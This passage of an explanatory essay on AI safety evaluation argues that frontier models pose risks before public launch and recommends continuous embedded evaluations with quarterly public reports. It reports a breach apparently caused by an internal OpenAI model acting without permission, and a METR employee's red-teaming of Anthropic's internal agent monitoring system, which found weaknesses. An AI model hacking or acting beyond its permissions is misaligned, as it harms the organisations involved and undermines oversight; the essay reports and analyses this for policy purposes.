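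The Hugging Face breach is their best example, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Brundage and colleagues likewise wrote that a model can cause harm even if a company never deploys it externally. OpenAI's own actions also support this view. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its training after the breach, and OpenAI's September guidelines call for safety documents before a frontier training run continues.

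On this view, an extra month of testing before launch could add to the danger, because a capable model would spend another month in a weak test environment. A rule that applies only at launch might also encourage companies to avoid it by keeping their strongest models internal.

The argument is convincing for models that might hack or act without permission, but less so for misuse. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is much less dangerous when a few thousand employees can use it than when millions of strangers can, so launch is still the most important deadline for misuse tests.

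Focusing on internal use also doesn't remove deadlines. The 2026 emails were about internal tests, and OpenAI's executives still cited the release schedule in their replies. A company that needs a model by a certain date may rush every earlier stage as well as the last one.

Embedded evaluators have been short of time too. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

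Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The evaluators would control the text, and the company could remove only sensitive information. Any single launch date would matter less, because the evaluators would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, but so far these are voluntary promises that either company could withdraw.
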